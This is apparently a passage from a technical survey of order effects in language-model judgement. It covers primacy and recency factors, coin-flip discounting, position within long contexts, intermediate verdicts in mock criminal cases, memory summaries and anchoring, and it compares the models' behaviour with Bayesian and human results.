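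When a question has more than two options, rotating them pairs each option with each letter once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) applies this method to 41 models on 12 benchmarks and counts a flip when the model chooses a different option, whatever its letter. A model that always answers A therefore flips on every question. The paper proves that under balanced rotation a common measure of letter bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, equals the flip rate times the unevenness of the letters among the questions that flip. A model that flips on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 0.05 therefore gets the same score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 0.20.

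Balanced rotation gives every letter an equal chance to help or hurt each option, but individual answers can still flip between rotations. Ok and colleagues found that flips concentrate on questions where the model's two leading options have similar probabilities. They also showed that accuracy under any two rotations can differ by at most the flip rate. A low flip rate therefore guarantees stable accuracy, but accuracy can also be stable when many answers flip, because the flips can cancel out.

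## Recency and primacy: which position carries more weight

Experiments on order are easier to compare if one asks how much influence each position has on the final judgement. A simple descriptive model gives every position a factor, which multiplies the weight of evidence of whatever item stands there:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + ... + cₙwₙ

Here w₁ is the weight of the first item and c₁ is the factor for the first position. If every factor is 1, the formula is Bayes's rule for independent items. Factors that rise from first to last produce recency, and factors that fall produce primacy. If the factors are high at both ends and low in the middle, their graph is U-shaped and the model gives the middle items less weight.

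The warehouse example had even prior odds and Bayes factors of 4 for the petrol and 1/3 for the empty alarm log. Suppose the first item gets half its weight, which is the same as taking the square root of its Bayes factor, and the second gets its full weight. With the petrol first, the odds are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, a credence of 0.40. With the log first, they are 0.577 × 4 = 2.31, a credence of 0.70.

| Factors for first and second place | Petrol first | Log first |
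|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (Bayes) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 and 1 (recency) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 0.5 (primacy) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last row has no order effect, although a reasoner with these factors takes all evidence at half its value. An order effect needs factors that differ from each other. For two items, the log-odds with B first minus the log-odds with A first equal

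(c₂ − c₁) × (w_A − w_B)

In the recency row, the gap is 0.5 × (6.02 + 4.77), or 5.4 decibans. If the alarm log had supported a deliberate fire as strongly as it now opposes one, the same factors would give a gap of only 0.6 decibans. So the factors determine the direction of an order effect, but its size also depends on the difference between the two items' deciban values.

The factors describe a model's answers but don't explain what in the network produces them. The formula also assumes that each item's contribution doesn't depend on the other items, and that assumption is badly wrong for some models.

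### One supportive result at four positions

Igoe and colleagues come close to measuring the factors directly with a position probe, in which they move one supportive result among nine neutral ones. They took the hypotheses from EDB-Bio, a benchmark they built from published data in three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. Each result is a structured card describing the experiment and its statistics. The team used 256 cases from each field.

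Two of the seven models are settings of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that can state a probability immediately or write a reasoning trace first. The team trained three versions of this model, called Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities. Two of them write a probability, one with a trace and one without, and the third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text. The other two models are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort.

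The table gives the log-odds at position 1 minus the mean log-odds at positions 4, 7 and 10. A positive value means the result moves the model more when it comes first.

| Model | First minus later positions (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, no trace | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with trace | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, no trace | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
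| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with trace | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Four models give the first position more influence than the later ones. Claude Opus 5 and Ibis0 with a trace give it slightly less, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows no clear difference. All these effects are small. The largest, +1.01 decibans, multiplies the odds by 1.26, which would raise a credence of 0.50 to 0.56. The effect for Claude Opus 5 would lower a credence of 0.50 to about 0.48.

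The value compares the first position with the average of the other three, so it doesn't show whether influence rises or falls steadily along the list. In Ibis0 without a trace, the value is positive, but the last position counts as much as the first, so the factors form a shallow U. The value for Claude Opus 5 is negative, which shows only that the first position counts for less than that average.

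Writing a reasoning trace changed the contrast by −0.49 decibans in Qwen3 (interval −0.96 to −0.01) and by −0.45 in Ibis0 (−0.54 to −0.36). The Qwen3 interval only just excludes zero, so the result depends mostly on Ibis0. Igoe and colleagues describe the trace as reducing primacy, which is true of both models, but in Ibis0 it replaced a primacy bias of +0.18 with a larger recency bias of −0.27.

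Good forecasts do not guarantee a small order effect. The classifier had the best Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) of all the models, but also the largest order effect.

A second experiment tested whether the weights of separate results add. The team took a supportive result, reversed its direction to make an equal and opposite one, and showed each model each result alone and both together. If weights add, the pair should change the log-odds by the sum of the two separate changes. The team averaged the pair over both orders to cancel the order effect. The remaining discrepancy was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 without a trace, 2.87 for Qwen3 with one, 4.16 for the classifier version of Ibis0 and about 1 for its other two versions. It was 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Qwen3 without a trace, the discrepancy is about eleven times the position effect,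 so position factors alone would describe its judgements poorly.

### Twenty observations of an unknown function

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) compared a language model with a reasoner designed so that the order of the evidence cannot affect its predictions. The task is to predict the values of an unknown function after seeing some of its points, such as y = 0.20 at x = −1. Because each observation includes its own x, shuffling the list doesn't change the evidence about the function.

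Lei and Cooper drew functions from six families and, for each function, revealed the same 20 points in three orders: most informative first, least informative first and random. They did 60 runs for each order. After each new point, they asked the model for the function's value at 41 places, in separate queries and without written reasoning, and recorded its accuracy and the probability it gave to the digits of its answers. They then fed the same sequences to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that predicts a function and the uncertainty at every point. If its settings stay fixed, its final state depends only on which points it has received.

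The Gaussian process grew steadily more certain and reached the same final state in every order. The language model's confidence fell at first and then recovered. The low came earlier when the most informative points came first and later when the least informative ones did. These differences are not order effects, since at any given stage the model had seen different points under each order. But Lei and Cooper report that the model's results could still differ between orders after it had seen all 20 points.

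Lei and Cooper's summary measures track accuracy and confidence at each step and record when confidence was lowest, so they give little evidence about which positions carry more weight. In a variant of the experiment, they inserted a false point into a sequence of 19 true ones, at either step 11 or step 19. Accuracy recovered less after the late insertion, which they attribute to the smaller number of true points that followed. That number wouldn't affect an order-invariant reasoner's final judgement, because it would have seen all 19 true points by the end in both cases. The weaker recovery therefore suggests a recency effect but doesn't prove one, because Lei and Cooper chose the place and size of the false value separately for each insertion.

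### Old coin flips against new ones

Long runs of coin flips allow a finer estimate of how influence changes with position. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave eight small open models sequences of 100 flips and read the probability of heads from the next-token probabilities. They compared the results with a Bayesian calculation that keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a discount γ before adding each new flip, so a flip k places before the latest one counts γᵏ as much. When γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian calculation.

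The best-fitting discount factors ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for that of Mistral-7B. At 0.91, a flip ten places back counts 39% as much as the latest, while at 0.31 even a flip two places back counts less than 10%. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models generally discount more heavily. Of the three pairs in their table that allow the comparison, Gemma and Llama fit this claim, but Mistral discounts less after tuning (its factor rises from 0.69 to 0.91).

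Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, apply the discount by raising the old probabilities to the power γ and rescaling them before each update. For a yes-or-no claim, this multiplies the old log-odds by γ, so the item in position i of n gets the position factor γ to the power n − i. With two items and γ = 0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 1, as in the recency row of the warehouse table. The one difference is that the discount also shrinks the prior log-odds, to a quarter of their original value after two items. This has no effect in the warehouse example, where the prior log-odds are zero.

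However, these discounts are weak evidence of a mistake. In the experiment that Gupta and colleagues used to fit them, the coin came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. The order was therefore informative, because someone who thinks a coin's bias may change should give recent flips more weight.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters on a coin that stays the same. They showed each model a record of earlier flips and then 16 new ones, and varied the share of heads in each part. From the answers they estimated how strongly the final prediction depends on the share of heads in the old record (a) and in the new flips (S). The old record is then worth 16 × a/S new flips, so a model with a = 0.6 and S = 0.3 would treat it as worth 32. An ideal Bayesian would treat a record of 64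 flips as worth 64 new ones.

In the nine models, 64 old flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones. Li, Wu and colleagues do not call this recency, but each old flip had only 31 to 83% of the weight of a new one, even though the coin gave no reason to prefer either. The largest models were no closer to equal weighting than the smallest.

This is a much milder discount than the earlier coin experiment found. With γ = 0.91, the weakest discount in that experiment, 64 old flips followed by 16 new ones would count as much as about 5 new flips. Values of 20 and 53 correspond to γ of roughly 0.967 and 0.995. The changing coin may explain some of the difference. The method may too, since one experiment measured the probability the models assigned to the next flip and the other mainly used estimates the models stated when asked.

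The format of the evidence also affects these numbers. When Li, Wu and colleagues replaced the record with a summary of its counts, still placed before the new flips, the same 64 observations counted as anything from 9 to 151. So a factor estimated from a list of raw results may not apply to a paragraph that reports their total. The new flips also appeared on a separate line that introduced them as new observations, which could have drawn extra attention to them.

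### Finding a fact and weighing it

The best-known position curve comes from a different kind of task, finding the information that answers a question in a long context. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues varied where that information appeared. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), they tested multi-document question answering and value lookup in lists of key-value pairs, with models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3. Accuracy was highest when the information was at the very beginning or end and fell considerably when it was in the middle. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports the same drop in newer models (Qwen3) on the same task, before any correction.

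Retrieval of this kind tests whether a model finds a fact. Weighing evidence also requires the model to give each fact the right influence. Missing an item is like giving it a factor of zero, so the two abilities are connected, but the same average can result from different faults. Suppose the petrol report is in the middle of a long file. One model overlooks it a fifth of the time, leaving its credence at 0.50, and otherwise uses it correctly, reaching 0.80. Another always finds it but gives it a factor of 0.8, for a credence of 0.75 every time. Their average log-odds are equal, but better search would fix only the first model.

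*The Position Curse* (2026) also distinguishes finding an item by its content, as in *Lost in the Middle*, from finding it by its position, as when someone asks for the second-to-last entry. The weighing experiments require neither, because every item either bears on the answer or is meant to be ignored.

Newer long-context tests show large differences between models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a context filled with other problems and their worked solutions, using 50 problems per condition. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle, at three context lengths (in thousands of tokens).

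| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

With 50 problems, differences of a few points are not meaningful, and only six of the 27 drops were significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, the middle position sharply lowered some models' scores while leaving others unharmed. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. When the filler consisted of problems without solutions, all four of the newest models (MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) lost 16 to 56 points.

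This experiment varied the position of the question rather than the position of evidence about it, so the errors are probably failures to identify the task. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought accuracy at 8K to within 4 points of the normal end-position score in all nine models, so they could solve the problem once it was clear which one to solve. A flat curve on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model would weigh five conflicting witness reports equally. The experiment also didn't test the beginning of the context, so it can't show a full U-shaped curve.

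### Why studies disagree on direction

Much of the variation in the size of order effects comes from conflict between items. The swap formula multiplies the difference between the factors by the difference between the items' weights, which is greatest when the items point in opposite directions. This is one reason to expect large swap scores like those of Li and colleagues, who paired images and recordings with contradictory text and found effects of about 2 to 21 decibans. In the biology probe, moving a single item among neutral ones produced effects of about 1 deciban at most. The two experiments also used different models and kinds of evidence, so conflict may not explain the whole gap.

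When sources conflict, models can favour either the earlier or the later one. The image and speech models favoured the later source, while the small Gemma model that Fitch tested favoured the earlier of two conflicting notes, by 1.5 to 7.7 decibans depending on the template. The preference was strongest when the notes were identical except for the recommended word. In one comparison, giving the two notes different wording reduced it from 7.7 to 5.5 decibans. Presenting one note in the text as an official guideline and the other as a fresh update had about four times the effect of position.

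Models from different families respond differently to the same material. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models text and numbers that contradicted each other, with cues to which source was more recent. Accuracy was generally higher when the more recent source also came later in the prompt. Gemma models were accurate in either order, some Qwen3 models were more sensitive to order, and model size made no consistent difference. In the biology probe, identical lists produced primacy in one model and slight recency in another. A claim that language models show primacy or recency therefore needs to specify at least the model and the kind of evidence.

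The number and length of the items probably matter as well. Fitch's notes were only about a sentence each, so both were close to the question. In a sequence of 80 coin flips, the earliest ones are much further away. Even the short filler that Li and colleagues put between their two sources usually increased the advantage of the later one. The same model could therefore show primacy with two short notes and recency with a long file. To check this, an experimenter would have to lengthen the gap in steps while keeping the notes, the model and the position of the question the same.

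Studies also differ in what the model writes before it answers. If it has to rate every item in turn, as in experiments on judgements of guilt, its earlier ratings join the evidence in the context. A reasoning trace also adds text, and its effect depends on what it contains. In the biology probe, it shifted influence towards later items. In the experiment with the unchanging coin, the old record of 64 flips carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones once the model wrote out the counts in its reasoning, so the discount nearly disappeared. The final answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong, which suggests that the model was relying on its own tally instead of the original flips.

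A long trace can also make the original evidence harder to find. *RecaLLM* (2026) reports that models retrieve information from their context less accurately after long reasoning, and attributes this to the many related but distracting tokens that the reasoning adds. A short trace that lists every item with its weight might therefore reduce an order effect, while several pages of discussion could make the model more likely to overlook items the discussion never mentions.

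## What happens when the model must judge before all the evidence is in

People often ask a model for a judgement before they have shown it all the evidence. A user might paste in a lab report, ask what it suggests, then add an alarm log and ask again. The first judgement stays in the conversation, so the model reads it alongside the evidence when it answers the second time. Its final judgement can therefore depend on its earlier one as well as on the order of the evidence.

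An ideal Bayesian would give the earlier verdict no weight. Let J be the fact that the model stated a certain credence after reading A. The model computed J from A, plus whatever randomness went into picking the tokens, so given A, J is as probable if H is true as if it is false:

P(J | H and A) / P(J | not-H and A) = 1

Real models may not treat J this way. Suppose a model in the warehouse case treats its own verdict as an independent report with the same Bayes factor as the evidence behind it. With the petrol first, it states 0.80, counts the factor of 4 twice and ends at odds of 4 × 4 × 1/3 = 16/3, a credence of 0.84. With the alarm log first, it states 0.25 and ends at odds of 1/3 × 1/3 × 4 = 4/9, a credence of 0.31. The correct answer is 0.57 in both orders, so this double counting would produce primacy.

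The ratio of 1 is based on the assumption that the model could extract everything from A again without help. If it did a long calculation in an earlier turn, it may be sensible to rely on the result, because a second attempt could go wrong. A bare number is of little help in this way.

### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists have a standard account of how people handle this situation, the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). A person holds a degree of belief S between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each item:

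S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_(k−1) is the belief before item k, s(x_k) is the person's evaluation of the item, R is the reference point for that evaluation, and w_k is an adjustment weight. When people judge whether each item supports or opposes a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1. The weight is α × S_(k−1) for opposing items and β × (1 − S_(k−1)) for supporting ones, where α and β represent how sensitive the person is to each kind. An opposing item therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, which Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect.

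For example, set α and β to 1, start at 0.5, and let an incriminating item have the value +0.6 and an exonerating item −0.6. With the incriminating item first, belief in guilt rises to 0.80 and then falls by 0.80 × 0.6 to 0.32. With the exonerating item first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises by (1 − 0.20) × 0.6 to 0.68. The later item has more influence in both orders. The two results differ by α × β times the product of the two items' strengths, here 0.36, whatever the starting belief.

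Two items on the same side produce no order effect, because each moves the judgement a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 0 or 1. The position-factor model instead predicts a small order effect for any two items of unequal weight, even if they agree.

These calculations describe someone who judges after every item. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) summarises Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for people who judge only at the end. For short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy when people make a single final judgement and recency when they judge step by step. For complex tasks, such as legal cases, they predicted recency either way, because people find it hard to hold many items in mind and fall back on updating item by item.

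Qiao and Lagnado tested this on 159 people, who read a criminal case with four items of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Those who judged after every item put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when it came first. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no reliable order effect, contrary to the prediction for complex tasks. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second as a block. Their final averages, 0.61 with the prosecution last and 0.55 with it first, did not differ significantly. So clear recency appeared when people judged all the evidence item by item, but not when they judged only the first set that way.

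The step-by-step group also roughly followed Bayes's rule at each step, given the prior and likelihoods they had just stated, yet their final judgements differed widely between the two orders. This can happen if people assign an item different likelihoods depending on its position in the sequence. Checking that each update is coherent therefore doesn't show that the updates are coherent as a whole.

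A language model has no memory load to relieve, and the human predictions may fail for that reason alone.

### Six criminal cases with one rating or two

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) took an experiment that Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025) had run on people in Poland and ran it on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). They used simplified versions of six real criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order. The model rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) and could write only the number. In about half the trials, it gave one rating at the end. In the rest, it also rated guilt after the first of the two parts, and that rating stayed in its context.

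Bessis and colleagues ran 720 independent trials for each model under each system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The human data consist of 715 final ratings by 120 participants, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. These are the mean final ratings under the basic prompt:

| | Ratings | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Order effect |
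|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | one | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | one | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The later part counts for more in every row, and the extra rating makes the order effect larger for both models and for people. Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the pattern, because repeating the baseline at a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1 gave almost the same average ratings.

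The 0.23 difference for GPT-5.2 is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.25 based on the spread of the ratings. Random assignment gave the groups slightly different mixes of cases, and the cases differ enormously in how guilty the defendant looks. In an analysis that adjusts for the case, GPT-5.2 shows clear recency across the two procedures combined, and the effect is significantly stronger with two ratings. Most of this model's order effect may therefore come from trials in which it had to give a rating halfway through the evidence.

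Subtracting the one-rating means from the two-rating means shows what the extra rating did in each order:

| | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.33 |
| People | −0.54 | +0.39 |

In people, the extra rating moved the final rating towards whichever side came last. Earlier studies had found the same pattern with advertisements, and Bessis and colleagues call it an evaluation bias. In GPT-4o, the extra rating raised the final guilt rating in both orders, which they call a measurement bias. GPT-5.2 falls between the two, since its rating rose clearly only when the incriminating part came last. In a joint analysis, the average effect of the extra rating differed significantly between the two models and people. The increase in recency did not differ significantly, so the gap between 0.93 points for people and 0.37 for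 GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be anchoring on its own first rating, but this fits poorly with the results when the exonerating part came first. The first rating was presumably low in those trials, so anchoring on it, or counting the exonerating evidence twice, should have lowered the final rating. Instead, the final rating rose by 1.27 points. A contrast effect would explain that rise but not the rise of 0.70 in the other order. Explaining both seems to require a contrast effect and a general tendency for GPT-4o to give higher ratings the second time it is asked.

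The design can't separate the effect of judging guilt from the effect of answering any question. The extra rating splits the case into two exchanges, so the second part follows a reply from the model rather than the first part. Bessis and colleagues propose asking a neutral question halfway through instead. If final ratings still shifted, the interruption would be responsible.

They also tried three other system prompts. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason thoroughly, and the third to be prepared to justify its rating from details of the case. Only the prompt to reason thoroughly reliably reduced the order effect in GPT-4o, by 0.32 points from an average of about 1.5. In GPT-5.2, none reduced it, and the justification prompt increased it by 0.39, nearly doubling it. The expert and justification prompts also increased the effect of the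 extra rating in GPT-5.2. These results are less surprising given that the model could write only a number, so its visible answer had no room for the careful reasoning that two of the prompts asked for.

### Newer models and the timing of the question

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, studied the same variable, whether the listener updates while the evidence is being presented or only at the end. They report that many models diverge from human behaviour and that positional biases are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

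Both claims are hard to reconcile with the criminal cases, where the extra rating strengthened recency in people and in both GPT models. The closest thing to an opposite effect came in the trials with the exonerating part last, where the extra rating lowered people's guilt ratings and raised GPT-4o's. The newer model also had a much smaller order effect, averaging about 0.4 points against 1.5 for the older one.

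The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Bessis and colleagues compared just two models, both from one company, on one kind of task, and a trend across many models can easily have exceptions. The choice of measure also matters. The extra rating multiplied the order effect by about 2.6 in GPT-5.2 and 1.5 in GPT-4o, so the newer model is more sensitive to timing by that measure, although the 2.6 depends on the uncertain 0.23. The broader claim is based on more models, but it would still be unwise to assume that a new model is better or worse than the one it replaces without testing both on the task in question.

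### How a visible answer affects the next one

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the influence of a stated answer more cleanly by keeping both exchanges and changing only whether the model could see its first answer. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it an answer from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100%. The second model's answer matched the first, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx". The model's own first answer was visible in half the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

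The main tests used Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice.

Part of that difference may be harmless. The models ran at temperature 1, so a model that gives one of two options a probability of 0.8 will give different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of independent pairs. If the first answer is visible, the model can repeat it, which removes this noise without changing the model's underlying preference. The token probabilities are stronger evidence of bias. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although the answer contained nothing new about the city. They report this choice-supportive bias in Gemma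 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice markedly more weight than supporting advice. They compared each change in probability with the Bayesian prediction, because a bigger drop after criticism is not in itself a mistake. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and the adviser is 70% accurate. Agreement should multiply the odds by 7/3, raising the probability to 0.90, and disagreement should multiply them by 3/7, lowering it to 0.63. The fall is larger than the rise even though both pieces of advice are given equal weight.

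However, the prompt said that the adviser had been trained on exactly the same dataset, which is a reason to expect both models to make the same mistakes. Suppose that the adviser is right 75% of the time when the first model is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, which is still 70% overall. Agreement then has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 in favour of the first model's answer, and disagreement has a factor of 2 against it. Some asymmetry would be reasonable in that case, but both factors are smaller than 7/3, so shared mistakes would not justify giving opposing advice more than its full weight.

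When a model judges in stages, commitment to its first answer favours early evidence, while an exaggerated response to contradiction favours late evidence. In the criminal cases the second part always contradicted the first, so the response to contradiction should be strongest there. Commitment might have the larger effect if later evidence were irrelevant or weak. This could be one reason the mock-trial study *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) reports "sticky early impressions" in language models that play jurors. Its jurors get the background and evidence first and then an emotional speech by the defendant. But an appeal to emotion is weak evidence about guilt, so a juror that barely changes its judgement after the speech may be weighing it correctly.

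A model's stated judgements can affect one another even when no new evidence arrives between them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) had GPT-4o state priors, likelihoods and posteriors for a scenario about a doctor. When the likelihoods came first, its median prior was 95% and its median posterior 100%. When they came last, the medians were 80% and 95%. The odds implied by the two priors differ by a factor of almost 5. A prior is the credence held before the evidence, so being asked how likely the evidence is should not change it. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, but the effect was very large. An experimenter who asks a model for priors, likelihoods and posteriors in one conversation may partly be measuring the effect of question order.

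How the intermediate judgement is expressed also matters. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and whether it is correct, while the confidence a model states in words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to the answer. A workflow that writes "confidence: 90%" into the file after the first document may therefore be passing on the model's readiness to commit as if it were a measure of the evidence.

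Researchers can measure a model's credence partway through the evidence without affecting its final credence, which is impossible with people. They copy the conversation and ask the question only in the copy, so the original never contains the answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesBench* that most evaluations score only a final answer, and they propose tracking a model's beliefs turn by turn as evidence accumulates.

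### Updating from a summary

In long tasks, software often replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary to save space. The model then has its intermediate judgement in place of the evidence, rather than alongside it, and has to start its next update from that judgement.

A credence alone may not be enough to determine how far new evidence should move it. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future*, the study by Li, Wu and colleagues that compared old coin flips with new ones, distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it counts for (a different quantity from the weight of evidence in decibans).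 A full record of 64 flips and a sentence giving its totals should produce beliefs with the same content and a weight of 64.

Li, Wu and colleagues first checked this without any curve fitting. They picked records and summaries of 64 flips that led a model to the same estimate, to within 0.02, and added the same 16 new flips to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved by the same amount in both cases.

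The wording of the question changed the result as well. Here is how many new flips the 64 old ones were worth to the three largest models, under two questions that should have the same Bayesian answer:

| Model | Record, heads expected in 100 tosses | Summary, heads expected in 100 tosses | Record, probability of heads next | Summary, probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
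| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

When a model gives a summary of 64 flips the weight of only 9 flips, the next 16 flips have about 64% of the influence on its new estimate (16 out of 25), instead of the 20% they should have (16 out of 80). If the model gave the same summary the weight of 100 flips, the next 16 would have only 14% (16 out of 116). Replacing a record with an accurate summary can therefore make a model either too quick or too slow to revise its estimate, and no single correction would work for every model.

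The number of flips stated in the summary often has little effect. Raising it from 8 to 64 should make the belief eight times as hard to move, but in the three smallest models the measured weight changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight increased fifteenfold, more than it should have.

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and work out its weight each time from the text they can still read. They tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to a network's internal activations, to install the prediction that a record would have produced. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new flips almost erased the installed belief, while a neutral passage of the same length did not change it. A belief from a real record kept over 40% of its strength after the same flips. In Qwen3.8-27B, the installed belief lasted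 about as well as a natural one, so the account does not fit every model equally well.

When models wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave nearly full weight to a summary, as they had to a record. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the corresponding record. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that a memory summary should preserve how much evidence supports a belief, and that stating the count helps only if the model calculates with it.

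For a single yes-or-no claim, unlike a coin of unknown bias, an ideal reasoner can update from the current credence alone if the next piece of evidence is independent of the earlier ones given whether the claim is true. In that case, "0.80 for a deliberate fire" can stand in for the petrol report. But a newspaper's copy of the report isn't independent of it. A model that still has the original can recognise the copy, while a model that has kept only the 0.80 can't, and may count the petrol twice. If the newspaper story arrives before the software makes the summary, the model sees both reports together and can stay at 0.80, so the final judgement also depends on when the summary is made.

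## Anchoring on an early number

Anchoring occurs when an estimate shifts towards a number seen beforehand. For a language model, that number might be its own earlier verdict or something the user mentioned, such as last year's price, a colleague's guess or an irrelevant figure. Most anchoring experiments don't vary the order in which material is presented, even though psychologists often describe anchoring as giving too much weight to the first piece of information, which sounds like an order effect.

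### Two procedures and an index

In the comparison procedure, the experimenter first asks whether the true value is above or below some number and then asks for an estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, and those who saw 65 first gave higher estimates than those who saw 10. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave the same question to six small open models and calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. Because this famous experiment might be in the models' training data, the study also used other groups of countries and other pairs of anchors. The average estimate usually moved towards the anchor, but the size of the shift varied widely between models.

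The other procedure exposes the model to a number without the comparison. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) told models that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked for a pelican's weight in kilograms.

The usual measure of strength is the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

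Suppose that in half the runs a researcher asks a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 500 fjords, and in the other half uses 2,500. If the median estimates are 1,100 and 1,900, the index is 800 / 2,000 = 0.40. The index is 0 if changing the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. According to Huang and colleagues, studies of people usually find values of about 0.4 to 0.6.

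### Evidence, distraction and position

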